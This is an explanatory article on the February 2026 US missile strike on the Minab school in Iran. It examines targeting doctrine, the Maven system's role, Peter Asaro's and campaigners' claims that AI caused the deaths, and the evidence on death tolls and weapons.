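# Peter Asaro and arms-control campaigners on the Minab school strike

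## The strike, the campaigners and the basic terms

The Minab school strike was a US missile attack that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in Hormozgan province in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Amnesty International established that the school taught girls and boys on separate floors. Staff had begun calling parents to collect their children because the war had started, and some parents had arrived when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war by name, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The school building stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of that compound. By 2026 a wall separated the two, and Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the school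 had its own street entrance. As of June 2026 the US government had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible.

The strike started an argument about artificial intelligence within days, because US forces were using AI software to help choose and rank their targets in Iran. In November 2026 Peter Asaro, a scholar of robot ethics and a long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, said that an AI target list nobody had supervised led to the children's deaths. Other campaigners used the case to press for new law. Judging Asaro's claim requires knowing who normally does what before a ship launches a missile, and how software that proposes targets differs from weapons that pick their own.

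### How a fixed target gets from file to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US targeting doctrine, defines a target broadly as any object or entity that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders might consider attacking. A place can therefore be on a target list (the set of places or people a military has recorded as possible objects of attack) for years without anyone planning to hit it. The doctrine separates deliberate targeting, in which staff choose and review targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel calls for dynamic targeting, while a barracks suits deliberate targeting because it stays in place and analysts can study it for a decade. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran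 school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target.

The file on an imaginary naval barracks would begin as an entry in a database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. The database holds thousands of potential enemy locations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a reprint of Washington Post reporting. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a special "responsible producer" code may create, update or delete records in the controlled part of the database. If an analyst elsewhere notices that the barracks has closed, they can file a change request, which the responsible producer reviews.

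Next, someone nominates the barracks, usually the staff of a component commander, the officer in charge of the air, naval or land forces in the operation. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and record what the building does, why it matters to the enemy, what legal points it raises and exactly where a weapon should land. Once the folder meets the command's quality standard, the barracks moves to a list of candidates kept by the regional command. For Iran, that is US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Albergotti says its Iran list goes back decades.

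Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, the intelligence agencies give a second opinion on what the place is. In validation, a board confirms that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Every candidate is supposed to go through validation, but vetting is optional. The commander asks for it where there is a high risk that the file describes the target wrongly, or where the place may have both civilian and military uses. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it means that a building nobody has doubts about can reach the board without a second opinion on whether it is still a barracks.

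A separate no-strike list covers places protected by the law of war or the rules of engagement. Schools and hospitals are among the doctrine's examples. Staff are supposed to update the list continuously, and it protects a school only if somebody has recorded the place as one.

A military lawyer at each level of command also checks that nominated targets are lawful, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the strike. This review rests on the duty to verify, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. The rule appears in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined that protocol, but states widely treat the rule as binding custom. On Just Security's reading of US doctrine, CENTCOM cannot leave the duty to the agency that supplied the file, because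 CENTCOM's targeting officers, lawyers and approving commander each share it.

After validation, the barracks goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if any attack on it must meet a condition, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Neither listing is an order to attack. For each planning period, the components pick targets from these lists, staff merge the picks into one ranked draft, and the overall commander approves it. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star officer usually gives approval, or someone more senior when a target is sensitive.

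Planners then match a munition to the building and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and a component commander assigns the strike to a unit. For a Tomahawk, the long-range cruise missile at issue in Minab, that unit is a Navy ship, whose crew fires at coordinates other people developed and approved. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. After the strike, another team assesses the damage and the cycle starts over.

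In theory, many people work on a fixed target. But the doctrine lets staff run several of these steps at once, and most of the later checks start from the description in the file.

### Where Maven fits

The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for this work. It combines satellite images, radar, sensor feeds, intelligence reports and logistics data in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti says this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also propose targets and help staff decide in what order to hit them and with which munitions. According to the Post's sources, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during the planning for Iran.

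Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, ran inside Maven at least in early 2026. Accounts of its role differ somewhat. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents, and he judged language models to be a long way from making targeting decisions. The Post's sources said Maven and Claude together sped up the whole campaign. The software does not launch anything in either account. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that the AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or even days.

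What Cooper described is an arrangement with a human in the loop, in which a person must approve an attack before it happens.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody activates it. These are working definitions, since states have not yet agreed on a treaty that would define either term.

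Suppose a decision-support program goes through last night's satellite pictures of a coastline and lists eleven sheds that probably hide missile boats, with the most likely first. An officer studies the pictures, removes three sheds and sends the other eight forward for validation. If the officer never opens the list, it doesn't lead to an attack.

Now suppose a crew launches a drone with instructions to circle over a valley for four hours and dive on any air-defence radar that switches on. The crew has chosen the valley, the hours and the kind of target. The drone is an autonomous weapon because its sensors and software then determine which radar it attacks, where and when, and the attack can happen even if the crew goes home after the launch.

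When a crew fires a Tomahawk at a building, people have already picked the building and approved the coordinates. The missile can look like the second case because it steers itself for hundreds of kilometres, but its computer works out only the route, not the target. So the weapon that hit the school was not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. If AI had a part in the deaths, it was earlier, while people and software were building and checking the target list.

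Anthropic set a similar limit by forbidding the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It fell out with the Trump administration over that and other limits when Maven was already using Claude.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the two examples. An officer with three minutes for eleven sheds may simply pass all eleven along. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough automation bias. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Maven programme, warned Albergotti of the same danger, saying that people could come to rely too heavily on the machine and cut human review short. An attack of that kind would still have a human in the loop, but much of the dispute over Minab is about how much the human contributed.

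### Stop Killer Robots, ICRAC and what they want

Two organisations recur in the story. The larger is Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries and is a registered association in Geneva. On its *About Us* page, the coalition asks for a new international treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems, by which it means that states should ban some systems outright and put limits on the rest.

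The campaign's stated goals go beyond the treaty. It demands human control over any use of force, in policing and border control as well as in war, and it opposes reducing people to patterns of data, which it calls digital dehumanisation. These broader goals help explain why a campaign named after robots took up a strike by an ordinary cruise missile.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is older, smaller and more academic than Stop Killer Robots. Asaro and a few other scholars founded it in 2009. Its members are scientists, ethicists, lawyers, roboticists and other technical experts, and it works for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. ICRAC also sits on the steering committee that leads Stop Killer Robots, so the two groups mostly pursue the same goals.

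Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, which both investigated the Minab strike, also have seats on that committee, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. The coalition's head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, served on the board of Airwars until that year. The groups' findings about the school can be checked against satellite images, video and named victims, and do not depend on anyone's view of a treaty. Still, several of the groups that documented the deaths have ties to the campaign that later cited them.

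The campaigners focus most of their effort on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) noted that these weapons had no proper legal framework of their own when states met there in November 2026. The states agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

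The campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control. Broadly, this means that people must understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about exactly what it requires.

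## What Peter Asaro said about Minab

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of science, technology and media, and an associate professor of media studies at The New School, a university in New York. According to his staff profile there, *Peter Asaro*, he works mainly on the law, politics and ethics of military robots and drones. He has written about lethal robots in terms of human rights and just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when a war, or an act within one, can be justified. The New School also lists research on liability and punishment involving household robots and self-driving vehicles, so his academic work, like his campaigning, covers who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

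ICRAC lists the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the bioethicist Rob Sparrow as his co-founders. The group never limited itself to weapons that pick their own targets. In a statement it says all its members endorsed, ICRAC also calls for limits on the range and armament of unmanned systems with a human in the loop. Speaking for ICRAC at the CCW in March 2019, Asaro welcomed that states were spending less time on defining the technology and more on how people should control it. On that view, what the people working with the software do matters more than whether it is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system.

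Asaro's title varies between sources, mostly because some of them are old. He spoke at the CCW as ICRAC's vice-chair in August 2019, and an older ICRAC members page lists him in that post, with Sharkey as chair. ICRAC's current page lists Asaro as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair, so the change came after August 2019. One version of his ICRAC profile, *Peter Asaro*, still gives the earlier title, and his university calls him co-chair.

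In March 2026 the news agency AFP described Asaro as vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, a title that is harder to confirm. ICRAC lists him as one of its two liaisons to the coalition. He may also have been the coalition's vice chair, or AFP may have attached his old ICRAC title to the wrong organisation. Either way, he speaks for the campaign and studies its subject.

Asaro had opposed autonomous weapons long before the strike. Thomas (2013) wrote in *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* that Christof Heyns, who wrote a UN report on these weapons, had drawn heavily on Asaro's research. Nine months before Minab, Asaro (2025) told diplomats on ICRAC's behalf, in *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, that autonomous weapons were "likely to cause more civilian harm, rather than less". He therefore had a reason to suspect AI when a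 missile hit a school, and the case was useful to him. He also knew the subject better than most people reporters could have interviewed that week.

### The interview of 4 March 2026

AFP interviewed Asaro in Geneva four days after the strike, on the sidelines of UN discussions. States were due to decide later that year whether to open full negotiations on a treaty. Neither the United States nor Israel had confirmed hitting the school, and AFP had been unable to visit the site or verify the death toll.

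Larson (2026) reports in *Apparent AI use in Iran war raises daunting questions* that Asaro thought it likely both countries had used AI to identify targets in Iran. He inferred this from two things visible to outsiders, a planning phase that seemed very short and a large number of targets.

Asaro was right that the campaign used AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. But Asaro's inference from the number of strikes was less sound than his conclusion. A military that has kept target files on a country for decades, as CENTCOM has on Iran, can hit many places at short notice without software to find new ones. The number of strikes also doesn't show how a particular building came to be hit.

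Asaro told AFP that software can produce long lists of targets "much faster than humans can do it". His larger worry was about review, and he asked "to what degree are those humans actually reviewing the specific targets", meaning checking that each one is lawful and has military value before anyone authorises an attack. He also wondered whether people are still in control if they use the software to move faster than the enemy.

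A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, which makes the worry easy to understand. But that is the pace of the strikes. The reviews may have gone at a quite different pace, since many teams can work at once and staff can check a fixed target weeks or years before a war. Answering Asaro's question would require information about the people who handled each file, which he didn't claim to have.

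He also objected to what he called the "sales pitch" that military AI is more accurate than people. "We don't actually know how these systems work", he said, because they are classified and outsiders cannot see how they produce their results. When something goes wrong, it is hard to find out why. The complaint is fair, but the secrecy that keeps outsiders from confirming the Pentagon's assurances about the software also keeps them from showing that it caused a particular death.

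Asaro pointed to reports that the school had been clearly separate from the neighbouring military site for at least ten years, and said that whoever chose the target should have told the two apart. "But who is they?" he asked. Larson explained that the question was whether "they" meant a human or a machine.

Asaro suggested several things that might have gone wrong. If the attackers had used AI, he wanted to know how old the data was and whether the cause was a database error. The targeting might also have been accurate and the weapon might have fallen short. A more frightening possibility was that "the system actually reached some conclusion that ... the school was a threat", and people would then have to ask what its reasoning was.

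Of these failures, only a system judging the school to be a threat would require AI. A missile can fall short no matter who or what chose its target, and a database maintained entirely by people can go out of date. Suppose an analyst correctly recorded the building as a barracks, and nobody updated the entry after it became a school. A program that ranks targets would still rate it highly, and an officer working from a paper file could make the same mistake. Asaro did not choose between the possibilities, saying, "There are all sorts of ways for things to fail".

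### How the questions became a diagnosis

Others soon stated Asaro's view more firmly than he had. The Lemkin Institute for Genocide Prevention and Human Security, an American non-profit, retold it on 26 April in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026). According to the statement, Asaro suggests that flawed AI targeting was the likely cause of the strike, reasoning that because two Revolutionary Guard facilities stood nearby, an algorithm with old or faulty data probably mistook the school for part of the compound.

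Little of that reasoning is in the AFP interview. AFP itself identified the two Guard sites, and Larson reported them separately from Asaro's comments. He raised old data and a database error as questions, and only if AI had been involved at all. The institute's retelling leaves out the other possibilities he raised, that a missile fell short or that a system judged the school a threat. Unless Asaro said more elsewhere, the institute took one item from a list of possibilities and reported it as his diagnosis. It also dated the strike to 1 March, a day late.

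The Lemkin Institute's opening paragraph counts "over 150 schoolgirls in Minab" among the civilians whose killing it says AI sped up. Anyone who stops reading there will think an AI strike killed more than 150 girls. The institute later adds that the extent of AI's involvement "remains unclear", and gives a toll of more than 170 that includes both pupils and staff.

Something similar happened in the Arms Control Association's article *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which does not concern Asaro. The association, a US group that follows weapons policy, says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. In the next sentence it says the school was on an AI-generated target list, citing a preliminary assessment by CENTCOM. The two statements can hardly both be right, because if CENTCOM did find that, AI had at least some role.

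### The November statement

By November 2026 Asaro's position had apparently hardened. According to a paraphrase, he said that an AI target list that nobody had supervised led to the deaths of more than 150 children. His exact wording was unavailable, and searches in English and German did not find the outlet, date or setting. The Geneva conference of 16 to 20 November would have been an obvious occasion, but NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), published on the opening day, mentions neither Asaro nor Minab.

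The missing text matters because a few words could change the claim substantially. Asaro may have said that hardly anyone supervised the list, or that it may have led to the deaths, and whoever summarised him may have dropped the qualification. The Lemkin Institute's retelling is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Asaro's March remarks, which AFP quoted at length, are much firmer evidence of what he thinks.

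| Point | March interview | November statement, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Where the target came from | He asked who had failed to tell the school from the base | AI produced the target list |
| Human review | He asked how far people review each target | Nobody supervised the list |
| Cause of the strike | Old data, a database error, a weapon that fell short, or a system that judged the school a threat | The list led to the deaths |
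| Deaths | AFP, not Asaro, gave Iran's figure of more than 150 people | More than 150 children |

Without the full statement, we can't tell whether Asaro offered new evidence, but there was more to cite than in March. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review counted overreliance on AI among several causes. Asaro could also have read the Arms Control Association's article, whose phrase about an AI-generated list is close to his claim.

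Asaro could not have cited the Pentagon's findings because, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon still had not released them on 26 November. So if he had better grounds than in March, they probably came from officials speaking to journalists or from private conversations. He could still be right, but to go from asking whether AI was involved to asserting that it produced the list, he needed evidence about this particular target, not just better evidence that US forces used AI widely in Iran.

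### Four claims in one sentence

The November statement combines four claims: AI produced the list, nobody supervised it, the list caused the strike, and more than 150 children died. Each needs its own evidence, because some could be true while others are false.

The claim that AI produced the list could mean several things. Software might have searched satellite images, found the building and proposed it as a target. It might have taken an entry that analysts wrote years earlier and moved it up a ranking, or only summarised the file for a planner. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years, which is a reason to doubt the first meaning, the one most people will picture. New software could still have processed an old entry before it reached the ship, but in that case AI would not have produced the target.

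Asaro's claim that nobody supervised the list is very strong if he meant it literally. It would mean that no person checked the list before the attack, so staff would have skipped both validation and the commander's approval. A looser reading is that people approved the targets without examining them properly. This fits the question Asaro asked in March about how much review there was, which allowed for the possibility that there was some review, but not enough.

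Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, gave some support to the looser reading when he told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, but he was talking about AI-assisted targeting in general. To apply it to Minab, one would need to know who opened the file, when, and which pictures they looked at. A signature on the approval would disprove the literal claim but not the looser one.

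Whether the list caused the strike depends on what would have happened without the AI. Somebody still had to pick the target from the list and approve the strike. If an outdated entry would have gone through those steps without the software, the school would have been hit anyway. And if the missile was aimed at the compound and fell short, as Asaro thought possible in March, the list might have been accurate.

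Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". If AI simply copies what militaries already do, he said, it can speed up that type of error. On this view, the wrong entry causes the harm, and the software leaves people less time to notice it.

O'Connor compares Minab with a disaster that involved little or no AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. So people under pressure can mistake civilians for a military target without a machine's help. The crew had only minutes to decide, though, while the people responsible for the Minab file had years.

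Speed could also have mattered for a reason unrelated to the quality of the list. If planners had worked more slowly and struck fewer places on the first morning, the school might have finished sending its pupils home, and a missile might have hit an empty building a day later because of the same wrong entry. This is speculation, but if it is right, AI contributed to the deaths even though it had no part in the original mistake.

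The figure of more than 150 children appears to be the total death toll, misapplied to children alone. In March, AFP reported more than 150 people dead, citing Iran. In November, O'Connor gave 156 dead, including 120 children, which is close to Airwars' count. The Lemkin Institute had made the same mistake in April, when it wrote of more than 150 schoolgirls. It is unclear whether the error came from Asaro or from whoever paraphrased him. The number has no bearing on what AI did, but it is the easiest part of the claim to check.

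## How many children died and what hit the school

Iranian officials and state media published at least eight different tolls in the first two days, and one of them nearly matches the number in Asaro's claim. Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), a human rights group's report from 1 March, lists them in order. State media reported five dead, then 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85. Officials said 108 by the evening of 28 February, and Minab's prosecutor then announced 148, describing all of them as students. An Education Ministry official put the number of dead students at 149 on 1 March, according to Airwars. Someone relying on one of these later figures could in good faith write that about 150 children had died.

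Within days, officials were giving a higher total and a lower number of children. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 168 dead and a breakdown of at least 110 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and four parents, published by the judiciary's news agency on 3 March. The agency counted 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120 rather than 110. With either number, the categories total well under 168. Amnesty used the total of 168 "including over 100 children" and said it could not corroborate the number of dead. Iranian authorities also told The New York Times (2026) that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated that figure on 12 March but did not adopt it.

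The state of the bodies probably explains much of the confusion. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of them, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. When remains are that badly damaged, an early count can easily include the same person twice.

Iran later lowered its death toll. On 9 April the prosecutor announced 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) gives state television's count from 28 April, which omits the fetus but is otherwise the same.

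This revision is more believable than the earlier figures because Iran had a reason not to make it. The number 168 had become a national symbol. Iran's negotiators called their team "Minab 168", and the country's footballers wore the number on pins when they arrived at the World Cup. In September, after the revision, Iranian state outlet Press TV still mourned "168 martyred children" in *Minab’s school bell rings through grief as 168 empty desks stand* (2026).

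### Counting by name

Airwars researchers searched dozens of sources, including Iranian news reports, social media posts and interviews with relatives, for individual victims rather than starting from a total. They rebuilt family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who had died with them. They then combined reports to find ages and sorted the children into age groups from six to 13.

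Airwars publishes a range. The lower figure includes only deaths it can support well enough, and an official list isn't sufficient. When the prosecutor's list of 156 came out, Airwars found independent sources for 152 of them. It could find no second source for two of the children, so it counts them only in the upper figure, along with a driver whose name nobody has published. While Airwars had no names for the brother and cousin of one injured girl, it also counted them only in the upper figure, because they might already be on the list. The cousin, an eight-year-old boy, did turn out to be on it.

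The newest version, from 8 October, gives a death toll of 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. The lower total consists of 123 children, 29 women and five men.

Even this list may be slightly too long, because Airwars seems to have entered two boys twice under different spellings. In one pair of entries, the names are nearly identical and both ages are seven. In the other, the names differ only by a space in the first name, and one entry has no exact age. If each pair is one boy, the minimum falls to 121 children and 155 dead, almost exactly Iran's revised count.

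Airwars' count was not fully independent of the prosecutor's, because Airwars had his list and relied heavily on Iranian media. Human Rights Watch made a smaller check in early March, before either count existed. Among 57 names that the county governor's office had announced, it found from the birth dates that at least 48 belonged to children. It matched some names to a photograph, a casket or a body bag. The check is too small to establish the total, but it makes wholesale invention of victims very unlikely.

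On 1 July, the Associated Press (2026) published a reconstruction of the morning. Its figures of 157 dead and 123 children come from Airwars, so they are not a second count. The agency added testimony from people in contact with the families and a rough timeline. Staff learned at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began telephoning parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and was at a supermarket ten minutes later when he heard the explosions. By the end of the day, doctors at the hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies. This matches the officials' figure for that evening, although the officials had said that all 108 were students.

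The timeline also bears on whether a slower campaign would have spared lives, since another half-hour might have saved many more people. Airwars recounts that one teacher started calling parents herself, and that 14 of her 22 pupils had left when the missiles arrived and killed her and the other eight.

| Published in 2026 | Dead | Children among them | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 March | 148 | 148 "students" | Prosecutor, in Hengaw | Announcement before most identifications |
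| Early March | More than 150 | Not stated | Iran, quoted by AFP | Official statement |
| 12 March | At least 175 | Not stated | Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | Official statement to a newspaper |
| 16 March | 168 | Over 100 | Amnesty International | Iran's figures, uncorroborated |
| 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils | Prosecutor, in Airwars | Forensic identification and burial permits |
| 8 October | 157–168 | 123–125 | Airwars | Names and ages from many sources |

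Later writers mostly draw on the last two rows, sometimes combining them. In July, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) reported at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. Their figures appear to combine Airwars' total with Iran's count of pupils killed. The Bloomberg investigation that Erfan summarised in September reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

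"More than 150" is consistent with the total number of deaths but too high for children alone. Even with Iran's highest official toll of 175, subtracting the 34 adults Airwars has identified leaves at most 141 children. For Asaro's figure to be right, both current counts would have to omit nearly 30 children, even though families had more than seven months to come forward before Airwars' latest update.

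Other sources have also overstated the number of children killed. In July, Common Dreams reported that the strike killed more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers. *The Children of Minab* (Mohammadi, 2026) refers to 167 dead students in its title, but the publisher's note gives a total of 168 dead, 110 of them students. The correct figure is more than 150 people killed, about 120 of them children.

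### Which weapon it was

On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr released a few seconds of video showing a missile hitting a building in the naval compound. Trevor Ball, a researcher at Bellingcat, which investigates events using public images and video, identified the missile as a Tomahawk and worked out where the camera had been. Of the countries fighting in Iran, only the United States has Tomahawks. The Associated Press also located the scene near the school, according to the Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*.

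But the missile in that clip hit a different building, which OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) identifies as probably the clinic. Smoke is already rising from the direction of the school.

Iran's foreign ministry later released two more videos, which helped establish the order of the attacks. For *Two Waves of Bombing*, Bellingcat matched trees, buildings and a water tower to satellite pictures and used shadows to estimate the time of day. One video, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away between 10:30 and 11:30, shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The fourth explosion is in the area of the school, but another damaged building stands about 100 metres from the school, and Bellingcat couldn't tell which of the two that missile hit. Other footage shows the school smouldering at around the same time, which places the strike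 on it in this first wave. The second video shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two other buildings in the compound at least an hour later.

On 9 March Iranian state television published photographs of missile parts that it said came from the school. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* explains how journalists compared a circuit board and a motor component with Tomahawk parts photographed in Yemen. A contract number on one piece also led to a Tomahawk contract. The parts are therefore almost certainly genuine, but somebody had laid them out on a table before they were photographed. Egypt Independent reported that Ball acknowledged the images could not prove where the parts came from.

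No public image shows a Tomahawk entering the school. Amnesty's full report says that such a missile was "likely used", but that Amnesty could not verify what hit the school itself. A week later, Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Responsible for Killing Over 100 Children in Iran School Attack* (2026) said without qualification that a Tomahawk had hit it. This is probably right, because the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that the Navy fired Tomahawks in southern Iran that day, and according to The New York Times' sources, the military's own preliminary inquiry found that one of them struck the school.

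### How many missiles, and whether they missed

Most witnesses describe two missiles hitting the school. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class told Iranian media that the first hit the steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the second struck the prayer room, where staff had taken children for safety. Bloomberg also reported two missiles, one or both of which may have landed in the grounds. Iran's Education Ministry and the Los Angeles Times said there were three. The Associated Press could not verify any number.

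The accounts may differ because, as the video from the first wave shows, ten missiles landed in under a minute, and a person at the school could easily have mistaken an explosion next door for another hit on the building. The timing also makes it doubtful that the attack was a "double tap", as some reports call it, since that term usually means a second strike timed to catch survivors and rescuers. Two missiles less than a minute apart more likely belonged to one planned salvo, although the second may well have killed children who had survived the first.

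Iranian officials put the strike at 10:45, half an hour earlier than the teacher did. The teacher's time seems more likely. A satellite picture shows the school intact at 10:23, which fits both times, but reports reached social media only after 11:30. One mother said that the school called her at 11:08 and that her husband was arriving at 11:20 when the missile hit. The difference matters little for establishing the cause, but if the teacher is right, parents had about an hour after the official closure to collect their children, instead of half an hour.

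The damage makes it very unlikely that the weapon fell short, a possibility Asaro raised in March. Amnesty analysed more than 30 satellite images, as well as videos and photographs, and found the western half of the school in ruins, its roof collapsed in flat layers as it would after a hit from above. The nearest building under attack was about 74 metres away. Amnesty says the strikes also hit 12 other structures in the compound. Human Rights Watch, which tried to separate direct hits from fire and blast damage, counted at least eight impact points and probably ten, including the school. It found small round entry holes on several roofs.

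Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided, and rejected the idea that some had gone astray. A single stray missile might land 74 metres from its target, but that explanation is much less plausible when the other missiles hit separate buildings across the same compound, and even less so if two hit the school. The building was therefore almost certainly on the target list, though perhaps not as a school.

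### What the building looked like from above

A satellite image from October 2013 shows the school building inside the military perimeter, among guard posts. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, the guard posts were gone and three gates opened to the outside. Human Rights Watch dates the inner wall to between February and September 2016. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, puts the separation by the middle of 2015. Either way, the building had been separate from the base for about ten years when it was hit.

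How long it had been a school is less certain. Amnesty could not find the date it was converted. The lines of a football pitch were visible by August 2017, and Reuters dates the murals on the outer walls to 2018 at the latest. Pictures taken on school days between 2023 and 2025 show people outside the entrances. The school also had a website with photographs of pupils in class and an entry in a local business directory.

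Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) says the site "unmistakably presented as a school". This is fair, but the wall alone would not have identified it as one. Between 2022 and 2024 the Guards built more inner walls, which divided the rest of the compound into sections, and later gave those sections their own gates. An analyst who saw only a walled-off corner could reasonably have taken it for another section of the base. The pitch, the murals and the children at the gate set the school apart, but an analyst would have needed a sharp, recent picture to see them and a reason to look at that corner.

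The clinic's building had also changed use. The clinic opened in January 2025 under the Guards' naval medical service, with a sign at its own entrance on the main road, and a Tomahawk hit it too. This fits an attack planned from an old description of the whole site at least as well as it fits a wrong guess about the school alone, though planners might have known about the clinic and hit it anyway.

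The pictures show what an analyst could have seen before the strike, but not whether anyone looked. The wreckage doesn't show this either, because a Tomahawk does the same damage whether an officer copied its coordinates from an old file or a program suggested the building that week.

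## Whether AI put the school on the target list, and who checked it

Nearly everything the public knows about how the school became a target comes from US officials who spoke to journalists anonymously between March and September 2026. Most of them agree that a database still described the building as military years after it had become a school. The later accounts contain stronger claims about the part software played than the early ones do. Someone "familiar with" a strike may have worked on the inquiry or only heard about it in a meeting, so it also matters how close each speaker was to the evidence.

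### The accounts from March

The New York Times published the first detailed account on 11 March, eleven days after the strike. Its sources were US officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings, many of whom had only been briefed on them. They said CENTCOM officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency's "target coding" labelled the school building itself as a military target, so someone had recorded that building and not just the base around it.

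The sources could not say how the old data had reached CENTCOM, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had anything newer. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and investigators were examining that agency's work too. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, behind Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, which would help explain why a file on a provincial naval compound was out of date.

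According to The New York Times, investigators had already looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human error of wartime. They said Claude did not create targets directly, though it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

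Other outlets soon reported much the same story. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN about the outdated data and the coordinates, and KSL carried CNN's report under the title *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. *Pentagon Report* (Turse 2026) referred to a "targeting error". These reports are weaker confirmation than they look, because the sources may all have been repeating the same briefing.

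The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people for its article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also from 11 March, but only a few of them discussed the school building. One said that it had been identified as a factory and was an approved strike target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but not whether the missile had hit the school by mistake or somebody had thought the school was the depot. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". The article doesn't report any of the three connecting the school with AI. The people who described Maven suggesting and ranking targets were talking about the whole campaign.

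A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a list. The official was drawing on experience of US planning for war with Iran, and apparently had no inside knowledge of the strike.

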